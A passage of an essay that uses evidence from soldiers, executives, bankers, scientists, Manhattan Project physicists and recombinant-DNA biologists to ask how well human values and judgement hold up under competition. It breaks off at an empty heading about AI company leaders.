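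Good Authority's *Australia discovered that its special forces committed war crimes in Afghanistan* argues that senior commanders can still correct such a unit by enforcing rules and improving how the unit socialises recruits. Australian commanders had already let the Red Cross study the army's law and ethics training. But a study of classes won't reveal much about a patrol whose leader teaches something else in the field.

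The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that in a typical Second World War infantry company, no more than about a quarter of the men fired their weapons at the enemy, and often only 15%. He thought that ordinary men had learned from childhood that killing was wrong, and couldn't bring themselves to do it even when their own lives were in danger. Many people believed this for decades. If he was right, common-sense morality would be very robust under pressure.

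Marshall probably made the figure up, or at best guessed it. He said it came from group interviews with hundreds of companies soon after they had fought. In *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), the historian Roger Spiller found no sign in Marshall's surviving notebooks that he had collected such statistics. John Westover, who accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews, couldn't remember him asking who had fired. For *Canadians Under Fire* (2009), Robert Engen examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the war. The officers said their men fired readily, and some complained that the men fired too much. Soldiers who did hold their fire may have had no target or wanted to stay hidden.

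Without Marshall's figure, there is little reason to think that most soldiers refuse to kill armed enemies. Many still distinguish between people they may kill and people they may not, and they can suffer badly when a battle blurs that distinction. Ethics and Armed Forces (2025) recounts the case of Nik, an American marine who shot a 12-year-old Afghan boy who was firing at him and his comrades. Nobody could fault Nik legally, tactically or ethically, but he still can't get over the feeling that he did something deeply wrong.

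## Evidence from business and science: records, surveys and a model

Managers and scientists rarely make life-or-death decisions, but they compete for money, jobs and reputation for decades, which no experiment can reproduce. Their financial accounts, property deeds and published papers can help us tell whether they knew they were doing wrong, made an honest mistake, or felt that their rivals had left them no choice.

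### Why hockey players skated bareheaded

In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green, who played ice hockey for the Boston Bruins. Helmets were optional, and few players wore them. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), quotes a player who thought it was foolish not to wear one, but didn't "because the other guys don't". He thought everyone would happily wear a helmet if the league required it. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that people who watched the Bruins on television knew he didn't.

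Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Suppose that the safety of a helmet is worth 3 points to you, and that having an edge over a rival is worth 5 points to you and costs him 5. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Rival wears a helmet | Rival goes bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| **You wear a helmet** | You 3, rival 3 | You −2, rival 5 |
| **You go bareheaded** | You 5, rival −2 | You 0, rival 0 |

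If your rival wears a helmet, you get 5 by going bareheaded and 3 by wearing one. If he goes bareheaded, you get 0 by doing the same and −2 by wearing a helmet. You do better bareheaded either way, and so does he, so you both end up with 0 when you could both have had 3 by wearing helmets. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is common wherever people compete for rank, because one person can move up only if somebody else moves down.

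According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players who skate without helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. They want to be safe and understand the risk, so their behaviour is a coordination failure rather than hypocrisy. The good intentions of one player, Awrey, weren't enough to overcome it.

The table leaves out embarrassment. Chicago star Bobby Hull thought vanity was the main reason players didn't wear helmets, and other players feared ridicule. Schelling points out that a rule helps with this too, because nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet the league requires.

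Schelling also asks how many people have to cooperate before it is worth their while. A few shipowners can share the cost of a lighthouse and come out ahead even if everyone else uses it for free. But if enough boats hunt whales without limit, the crews that hold back gain nothing, however many of them there are, so a rule for whaling has to cover nearly everybody.

### Chief executives who win awards

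Business magazines' annual awards for the best chief executives are a contest for position. In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) studied what happened to companies after their chief executives won awards from major national media organisations.

Malmendier and Tate used features of the companies and their chief executives to estimate how likely each person was to win, then matched each winner with the non-winner whose estimated chance had been closest at the time. The two groups were also similar in most other respects, including some that Malmendier and Tate hadn't used for the matching. Comparing each company before and after the award would have been misleading, because chief executives tend to win after an exceptional year, and a more ordinary year usually follows with or without a prize.

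After the awards, the winners' companies did worse than the matched companies, both on the stock market and in their operations, but the winners' pay still rose. The winners spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. They were also more likely to practise earnings management, adjusting the accounts to make profits look better or steadier than they are.

Fame probably gave the winners more freedom to please themselves, which made them less aligned by the standard of the shareholders who employed them. Companies with strong shareholder rights did not decline after an award, probably because their shareholders kept the winners corrigible. Matching can't rule out every other explanation, because it only allows for recorded differences. If journalists pick people at the height of a fashion that doesn't show up in the data, the winners' companies might have disappointed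 investors anyway. But it is hard to see why a change in fashion wouldn't also affect companies with strong shareholder rights.

Malmendier and Tate can't say whether the awards do harm overall, because many chief executives who never win may work harder in the hope of winning, as German fighter pilots did when the bulletin praised a former comrade.

### Did mortgage managers see the crash coming?

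Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bought huge numbers of mortgages, bundled them together and sold investors shares in the payments. This practice, called securitisation, made it easy to lend to people who couldn't repay. House prices across 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who assembled the mortgage investments called them garbage.

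The bankers' values failed if they knew that a crash was coming and kept selling, but their judgement failed if they believed that house prices would hold up. A manager who earns a bonus by selling mortgage investments has a reason to sound optimistic at work, but no reason to lose money on a house. To investigate what managers believed, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, therefore looked up the managers' own homes in public property records.

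The study sampled 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a securitisation conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. It compared them with 400 analysts who studied shares in other industries and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and had also had good years, and the lawyers matched the managers in age and location. Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold homes during the boom, or at least avoided buying more, but the sampled managers did neither in 2005, near the peak.

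| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Mortgage managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought an extra home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the gap in purchases between managers and analysts is too large to put down to chance. The other gaps could be chance, but none of them is evidence that the managers knew more than anyone else. The managers were even more eager to buy, relative to the analysts, in Southern California, where the bubble was much bigger than in New York. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the managers' portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' from 2000 to 2010. Managers who sold mortgage investments did worse with their own homes than managers who bought them for clients.

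Cheng and colleagues checked several other possible reasons for the managers' purchases. Bonuses probably explain some of the buying, since the average income of managers who bought homes rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for analysts who bought homes. But a manager who expected the bonuses to stop should have bought a cheaper home relative to income, and there was little sign of that. The managers also didn't seem to be gambling with the banks' money. They typically borrowed about 80% of a home's price, as the other groups did, and they didn't favour states where it is hard for a lender to pursue a borrower who defaults.

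So most of these managers probably didn't see the crash coming. They could still have been dishonest, because few of them were poor borrowers with risky loans, so their own homes are little evidence of what they thought of such loans. A manager could easily have known that a particular bundle of loans was bad and still have believed that house prices would keep rising. Selling that bundle without a warning would be wrong by common-sense morality, whatever the seller expected the wider market to do.

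It is also unclear whether the managers' mistake was honest, because managers who had talked themselves into optimism for the sake of their bonuses would have bought second homes just as readily. In either case, harsher penalties for knowing deception would have done little to prevent the crash, because the managers had bet their own money on the same mistaken belief.

### Bankers and coin tosses

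In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested whether bankers become less honest when they think about their jobs. They asked half of 128 employees of a large international bank about their work and the other half about their leisure time. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing that favourable ones could earn them up to $200.

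Nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but an honest group should report favourable results about half the time. Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* reports 58.2% for those who had answered questions about work and 51.6% for the rest. If people lied only about tosses they had lost, the first group misreported about 16% of them and the second about 3%. A similar test on 133 people from other industries found no such difference. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture in parts of banking encourages dishonesty, but that bankers themselves are no less honest than other people.

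*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Reminding them of their jobs made no significant difference to their honesty. The Asia-Pacific bankers reported more favourable results than a fair coin would produce whether they had been thinking about work or leisure, so they cheated a little in both cases. They cheated just as much when the winnings went to charity.

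Both experiments are consistent with an effect of 2 or 3 percentage points, which would be much too small to explain a banking scandal. The first experiment had only 128 people, so the true effect there could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. In the Asia-Pacific sample, the reminder seems to have raised favourable reports by about 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

The second experiment also had trouble recruiting the right participants. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part. *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reports Cohn and colleagues' reply that banks with a history of misconduct had probably stayed out. The bank in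 Cohn and colleagues' own study had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes.

The reminder may not have worked in the Middle East. Rahwan and colleagues asked 71 bankers there who had just been thinking about work to complete the word "_ _ o c k". Only 2 wrote "stock", and 47 wrote "clock".

Cohn and colleagues' reply is plausible, but their claim still rests mostly on data from one bank, and many other experiments in which a brief reminder changed people's behaviour have failed to replicate. The refusals may be more informative than the coin tosses, because if organisations can decline a test of their honesty, those that agree will probably be the ones with the least to hide.

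### What scientists admit to

Science ought to be a favourable case for human alignment, because most people who go into it could earn more elsewhere and are trained to care about the truth. But they also need publications to get jobs and grants.

In 2020 the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity asked researchers in every field about their conduct over the previous three years, and about 6,800 responded. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) estimated that 4.3% had made up data at least once and 4.2% had falsified data. About half said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices, which are less serious than fraud but make research less reliable. The most common, at 17.5%, was failing to submit sound studies with negative results for publication.

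People may not admit to fraud even in an anonymous survey, so for the two most serious questions the researchers used a method called randomised response. In one simple version, you secretly roll a die and answer "yes" if you roll a 1, "no" if you roll a 6, and truthfully otherwise. Nobody else can tell whether your "yes" is truthful or came from the die. But if 20% of people answer "yes", about 16.7% did so because they rolled a 1. The other 3.3% must come from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so about 5% of people have committed the fraud in question.

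This method protects people who confess, but careless answers can inflate its estimates. If nobody had committed fraud but 5% of people ignored the die and answered at random, the same calculation would give a fraud rate of 2.5%. Also, most of the researchers invited to take the Dutch survey didn't complete it, and those who did may have been unusually honest or unusually worried about the subject.

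Scientists report much more misconduct by their colleagues than by themselves. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which 2–3% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, while 14–30% reported seeing a colleague do it. This gap may not be strong evidence that researchers lie about their own conduct, because each of them has many colleagues. If 3% of researchers are guilty, someone who knows the work of ten colleagues well has a 26% chance of knowing at least one who is guilty. Both sets of figures can therefore be roughly right if scientists are good at noticing misconduct. If they aren't, more of them must be guilty than admit it.

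Dutch researchers who reported more pressure to publish were also more likely to report engaging in questionable practices. This is a correlation between self-reports, and researchers who feel guilty about careless work may blame the pressure. Researchers who thought that reviewers would probably detect misconduct were less likely to admit to it. That could be because the risk deters them, or because those who have cheated successfully know how easy it is to avoid detection.

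How often people do these things also matters. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries, and found that questionable practices were widespread but not systematic. For example, if half of all researchers mishandled one study in twenty, only 2.5% of studies would be affected, and the literature would be in much better shape than the headline "half of scientists admit bad practice" suggests.

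### Racing to publish

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein avoided the problems of self-report by studying structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with objective measures of quality. *Race to the Bottom* (2025) argues that the most promising proteins attract the most competitors. Since most of the credit goes to the team that publishes first, a team working on one of these proteins risks losing it by taking longer to improve its results.

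The archive's data support this. The proteins that looked most important in advance attracted more competition, and researchers finished them faster but at lower quality. Quality might also have been lower because important proteins are harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists in large projects that paid them to determine many structures. These scientists had less need to publish first, and their drop in quality was much smaller, which it wouldn't have been if difficulty were the main cause.

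Teams therefore did the most important research least carefully, although every team would presumably have preferred to take its time. The biologists gave up an extra month of checking for the same reason the hockey players gave up helmets. They may have rushed even more because they overestimated the penalty for losing a race. In related work, Hill and Stein found that losing teams received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners, while the scientists they surveyed expected a much larger gap.

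### How standards can fall when nobody lowers them

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes how scientific methods could get worse even if no scientist deliberately cut corners. Its computer model simulates 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true.

Each lab puts a certain effort, e, into every study. Effort reduces false positives, which are results that seem to confirm a false hypothesis. If W is a lab's chance of detecting a true effect, its false-positive rate is

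W / (1 + (1 − W) × e).

With W at 0.8 and an effort of 75, the false positive rate is 0.8/16, or 5%, which is the usual limit in many sciences. If effort falls to 15, the rate rises to 0.8/4, or 20%. But a lab that puts in less effort can run more studies, because careful studies take longer. Labs publish their positive results and gain nothing from negative ones.

The table shows calculations for a simplified version of the model that leaves out replication studies. They cover the time the fastest possible lab would need to do 1,000 studies.

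| Effort | Studies | True findings | False findings | Total published | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 78 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 199 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 680 | 88% |

The lab with an effort of 15 publishes two and a half times as much as the careful lab. It makes a few more true discoveries, along with many more false ones. A hiring committee that counts papers will prefer its graduates.

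In the model, old labs close, and the most successful labs are the most likely to produce new ones, which inherit their methods with small random changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that 90% of labs start with an effort of 75 and 10% with an effort of 15, and that new labs copy existing ones in proportion to how much they publish. After five rounds of copying, the low-effort labs have grown from 10% to 92% of the total, and the share of published findings that are false has risen from 43% to 68%.

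This can happen without anyone being dishonest or even ambitious. Students learn their supervisor's methods and sincerely believe that this is how to do science. Better character wouldn't help unless it led people to question what they had learned, and those who questioned it would publish less and train fewer students. Unlike these students, the hockey players could see what was happening to them and vote to stop it.

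The model describes what could happen, and real science may differ. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of behavioural research and found that studies had become no better at detecting true effects, despite repeated calls for improvement. This fits their account of why advice alone doesn't work. But the model predicts that standards will fall, and the review found only that they hadn't risen.

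The model contained an error that went uncorrected for seven years. Smaldino and McElreath explain in *Correction to* their original article (2023) that every lab in it kept repeating other labs' studies at the original rate, whatever rate it had inherited. The programmers who found the error had rebuilt the model from scratch for *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023). Once they fixed it, the labs went through a short burst of checking one another's work, but standards still fell.

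### Fraud as a business

Some scientists cheat on purpose, with help from companies known as paper mills. These companies mass-produce fake research and sell authorship, often to people who need publications for a promotion. Reese Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole took 15 years to double. At those rates, after six years there would be 16 times as many suspect articles but only about 1.3 times as many articles overall.

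Some of that growth may come from better detection, since nobody looked hard for fake papers until recently. But Richardson and colleagues also found signs of organisation that better detection can't explain. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, a small group of editors handled 1.3% of the articles but 30.2% of those later retracted. Networks of authors and editors repeatedly dealt with one another's papers.

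Buying a fake paper is a value failure by almost any standard, but dishonest individuals did not create the market alone. Universities and hospitals that promote people by counting publications created the demand. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, argues that text-generating AI is pushing the cost of producing fake papers towards zero, while peer review remains expensive. Singer also expects software to help detect fake papers by looking for implausible ties between authors and editors, like those Richardson and colleagues uncovered. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time would be unlikely to spot these ties.

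### What reforms have changed

If the trouble comes from what science rewards, changing the rewards should work better than urging people to be careful. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* tests one such reform, random audits of labs, in a version of Smaldino and McElreath's model.

The arithmetic above suggests that auditors might need to check only a small share of papers. Hasty labs spread because they publish about 2.5 times as much as careful ones, so auditors have to close around 61% of them before anyone copies them. If a hasty lab publishes 199 papers over its lifetime and auditors check 1 paper in 200, there is a 63% chance that they will examine at least one of its papers. Real auditors would sometimes miss bad work or condemn good work, so they would need to check more. Unlike the banks that Rahwan and colleagues approached, the labs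 couldn't refuse to take part.

*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) uses a similar model to test a different change, in which funders reject proposals with weak methods and then choose among the rest by lottery. In the model, this reduced false discoveries, especially when combined with better peer review and more publication of negative results. Without funding that rewarded rigour, those two changes improved the published literature but did less to change how labs worked.

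These are simulations. The reform with the most real-world evidence is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and methods before they see the results. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Researchers began registering the main outcome of these trials in advance in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 published trials found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 afterwards. Some of this very large fall might be because the easy treatments had already been found.

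In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the results whatever they turn out to be. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that in psychology, 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. Researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt, so the gap probably overstates its effect. Still, hardly anyone believes that psychologists' first hypotheses are right 96% of the time. The format removes the reward for a positive result, but authors who dislike it can submit their work to another journal.

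Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 statistical tests from experiments in economics and found that preregistration alone did not noticeably reduce the signs of selective reporting. Studies with a detailed analysis plan, however, showed fewer signs of it.

There is also some evidence that ordinary research has improved. Paul Bogdan (2025) analysed about 240,000 psychology articles published since 2004 and measured what share of their significant results were borderline, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, about 26% of their significant results should fall in that range. The actual share fell from 32% around the start of psychology's replication crisis to nearly 26%, and samples grew. This is encouraging, but it can't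 show which reform was responsible, and researchers may have learned to avoid reporting borderline results because readers distrust them.

In the most recent large test of whether results hold up, Tyner and colleagues (2026) replicated only about 50% of the significant claims they retested, according to the blog Replication Index. They drew these claims from articles published between 2009 and 2018, mostly before the reforms had spread, so the figure is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of whether preregistration works. It also doesn't mean that half of the claims were false. If every effect were real but each new study had only a 50% chance of detecting it, about half of the replications would still fail.

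In 2024 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted an article that had seemed to provide the direct evidence reformers wanted. In the study, published in 2023 by a team led by John Protzko, four laboratories used preregistration, large samples and other recommended methods to make new discoveries in social science, and most of their findings replicated. The journal retracted the article partly because the team had not preregistered some of the analyses behind its main claim, although the article said it had.

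## Case histories: the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and advanced AI

Rushing a scientific paper into print seldom endangers anyone, but some scientists and executives have believed that their own work could kill huge numbers of people, and have had to decide whether to continue. The LessWrong commenter included nuclear weapons and advanced AI among examples of science that an average human couldn't do safely. The biologists who paused some of their work on recombinant DNA in 1974 are a useful comparison because they also had rivals.

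### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme with its main weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, recalled in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that in 1941 and 1942 his government believed Germany was ahead. Many scientists joined the project because they feared what Hitler would do with such a weapon.

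Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in early 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and agonised over whether to work on one. That August he asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Wertenstein wouldn't advise him but said he would not do such work himself. Germany overran Poland the following month, and Rotblat decided the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

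*Rotblat Account* describes how this reason stopped applying. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then an American ally. That autumn, a friend with access to intelligence reports told Rotblat that the Germans weren't working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The physicist John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

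Colleagues who stayed that winter may not have known what Rotblat knew. Martin Sherwin, the historian who interviewed him, was surprised that anyone at Los Alamos had heard so early, because direct evidence from an Allied mission in Europe did not come until December and took much longer to reach the laboratory. But Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and apparently nobody else left even then.

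The most common reason Rotblat's colleagues gave him for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it. This is his own impression of colleagues he disagreed with, and security officers had stopped him from discussing his decision to leave with them before he left.

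Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave a simpler explanation in a 1981 interview, *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*. He said that he joined because of the German threat, and that when Germany lost, it never occurred to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this immoral. He had joined for a good reason but forgot it while working very hard with people he liked. This is closer to a failure of judgement than of values, since he might have left if he had asked himself whether to stay.

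In early 1945 the physicist Robert Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the "impact of the gadget", meaning the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that it would get him into trouble with the security officers, but attended and dominated the discussion. About twenty people discussed why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. As Wilson recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, they agreed to continue because the United Nations was about to hold its founding conference, and if the bomb remained secret, the delegates would design a peace without knowing about the greatest threat to it.

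This was a serious argument, but it had a deadline. The conference opened on 25 April, and delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test. The scientists' second reason for continuing no longer applied either, but the work continued. The argument also called only for showing the world a bomb, which doesn't require dropping one on a city.

In November 1945, Oppenheimer gave his former staff his own explanation of why they had built the bomb, in a speech that Los Alamos reprinted as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He listed fear of the enemy, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the belief that the United States was the country where atomic weapons were least likely to lead to disaster. He thought these were all true, but that the real reason was "organic necessity", because a scientist cannot stop such a thing. If he was right, no news about Germany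 could have changed what they did. But Rotblat, who was also a scientist, did stop. Oppenheimer also warned that what people say about their motives may not be adequate. That applies to his own speech too, because his listeners had just helped to destroy two cities and needed some way to think about it.

### What the dissenters asked for

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory argued much more about how to use the bomb than those at Los Alamos did. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, points out that the Chicago scientists had largely solved their technical problems, while Los Alamos was racing to finish. This fits the experiments on haste, but the laboratories differed in other ways. Chicago had Leo Szilard and James Franck, refugees from Nazi Germany who thought a lot about politics. People who have finished their part of a job also have less to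 lose by questioning it.

In June 1945 a Chicago committee under Franck sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international ban. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They thought that if no ban was possible, this was another reason to delay using the bomb, because keeping it secret would prolong the American lead.

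The Franck Report predicted in June 1945 that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report was much less accurate about the weapon itself. It suggested that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, but the first test reached about that size five weeks after the report.

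Stimson's department asked four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, for their opinion. Five days after the date of Franck's report, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. That was modest and probably true, but it seems inconsistent with making a recommendation on such a problem.

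Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, note that Franck's group wanted a demonstration for the Allies, to prepare for arms control, while the panel judged it by whether it would make Japan surrender. An explosion over Tokyo Bay at night would have been spectacular, but its light would have faded to a tenth of its peak in about eight seconds, and the explosion would have left no damage to inspect. A forest near Tokyo would have been a better target, because the blast would have left a patch of flattened and burned trees about 3 kilometres across. Von Hippel and Yoshida think this might have done as much to end the war as bombing two cities far from Tokyo.

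Szilard tried to reach the president directly with a petition. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked for no atomic attacks in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. In a cover letter of 4 July 1945, he told colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have less excuse for silence. He softened the request to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that the bomb might be necessary if Japan refused to surrender after hearing the detailed terms. It had 70 signatures, including Szilard's. According to the introduction to the museum's copy, *Szilard Petition*, neither the president nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when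 many of them had stopped working for the project, perhaps to punish them.

The best evidence of what ordinary project scientists wanted is a secret ballot that the chemist Farrington Daniels held in Chicago in July. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled.

| How to use the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
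| In whatever way would bring surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Public demonstration but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

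You can read this as 83% in favour of some kind of demonstration, or as 87% willing to see the bomb used in war if necessary. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, because it might mean bombing an empty forest or a naval base with thousands of people in it. Few of these scientists wanted either to give up the bomb altogether or to let the army use it however it liked.

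### The case for finishing the bomb

There are good arguments that Rotblat's colleagues were right to stay. Franck's committee wrote that they had feared a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe. Glenn Seaborg, who served on the committee, later told the Academy of Achievement that young people who thought the bomb was a mistake hadn't lived through the terror of seeming to lose a race with Hitler. After Germany surrendered, the war with Japan was still killing people every day. The physics was no secret, so other countries would probably build bombs whatever the Americans did. Finishing the bomb also left open, at least in principle, how to use it.

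Stimson supported using the bomb because he thought only a tremendous shock would make Japan surrender. An invasion was due to begin in November, against a country with about 5 million troops, and he had heard that it might cause over a million American casualties. A demonstration might fail because the bomb was a dud, and there were very few bombs. He argued that the attacks saved far more lives, Japanese as well as American, than they took. Estimates of deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

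Stimson was defending a decision he had helped to make, and historians have challenged his account. *Four Days in May* questions whether he and his colleagues faced a simple choice between invading and bombing cities. Byers quotes the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before the planned invasion, even without the bomb or a Soviet attack. But that conclusion was not available in July 1945, and some historians doubt it. Von Hippel and Yoshida allow that the horror of Hiroshima may have created a stronger taboo against nuclear weapons than restraint would have.

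Scientists and officials also had different ideas of what the bomb was for. Project scientists interviewed for IEER's *Always the Target* remembered thinking until 1945 that it was meant for Germany. The committee in charge had discussed dropping the first one on a Japanese fleet as early as May 1943, and Stimson never heard a responsible member of the government suggest that it shouldn't be used. In March 1945 Groves told a superior that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. By then a scientist worried about the bomb could leave, sign a petition or keep working, but none of these was likely to change what the government did.

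The record therefore supports a charge of poor judgement against some of the people who built the bomb, who didn't reconsider when their original reason for building it disappeared, but not a general charge of bad values. Whether it was right to bomb the two cities is a separate question, which depends partly on whether the prospect of saving other lives can ever justify killing so many civilians. Such killing goes strongly against common-sense morality, but Stimson thought the number of lives the bombing might save was a strong reason to do it.

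### Recombinant DNA: a pause that people kept

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg couldn't rule out an epidemic of cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much easier way to splice genes into bacteria, and many laboratories wanted to use it.

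In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter called *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists worldwide to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. These precautions included using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments.

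Some scientists objected. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter but argued at Asilomar for ending the pause. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg feared that rough guidelines would become law. Regulators began to relax the rules within a few years, and nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research. That doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary, since nobody knew in 1974 how dangerous the experiments were, and waiting several months to find out did little harm.

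Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging of the three cases. Scientists in a competitive field, including two who had more to gain from the new method than almost anyone, gave up a head start. The pause worked much like a helmet rule in hockey, because a scientist who stopped could expect rivals to stop too.

But the biologists had several advantages that other fields may lack:

- The pause was short and covered only some experiments, so most people could carry on with other work.
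- Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the people who ran them knew one another.
- Most worked in public institutions. The US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the American research, and later made its grants conditional on following the rules. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that such an agreement would be much harder to reach now that so many scientists work for companies.
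- They had selfish reasons for caution. An escaped microbe would have infected their own staff first, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be sued.

Commercial pressure was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and the patent eventually earned over $200 million. In 1977 *Science* reported that a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the authorities certified it as safe. The researchers had destroyed the results and started again with an approved version, but they hadn't told the public.

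The organisers of Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was setting up a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make such weapons. A voluntary pause among people who trust one another does not stop others from continuing the work in secret.

### What the leaders of AI companies say

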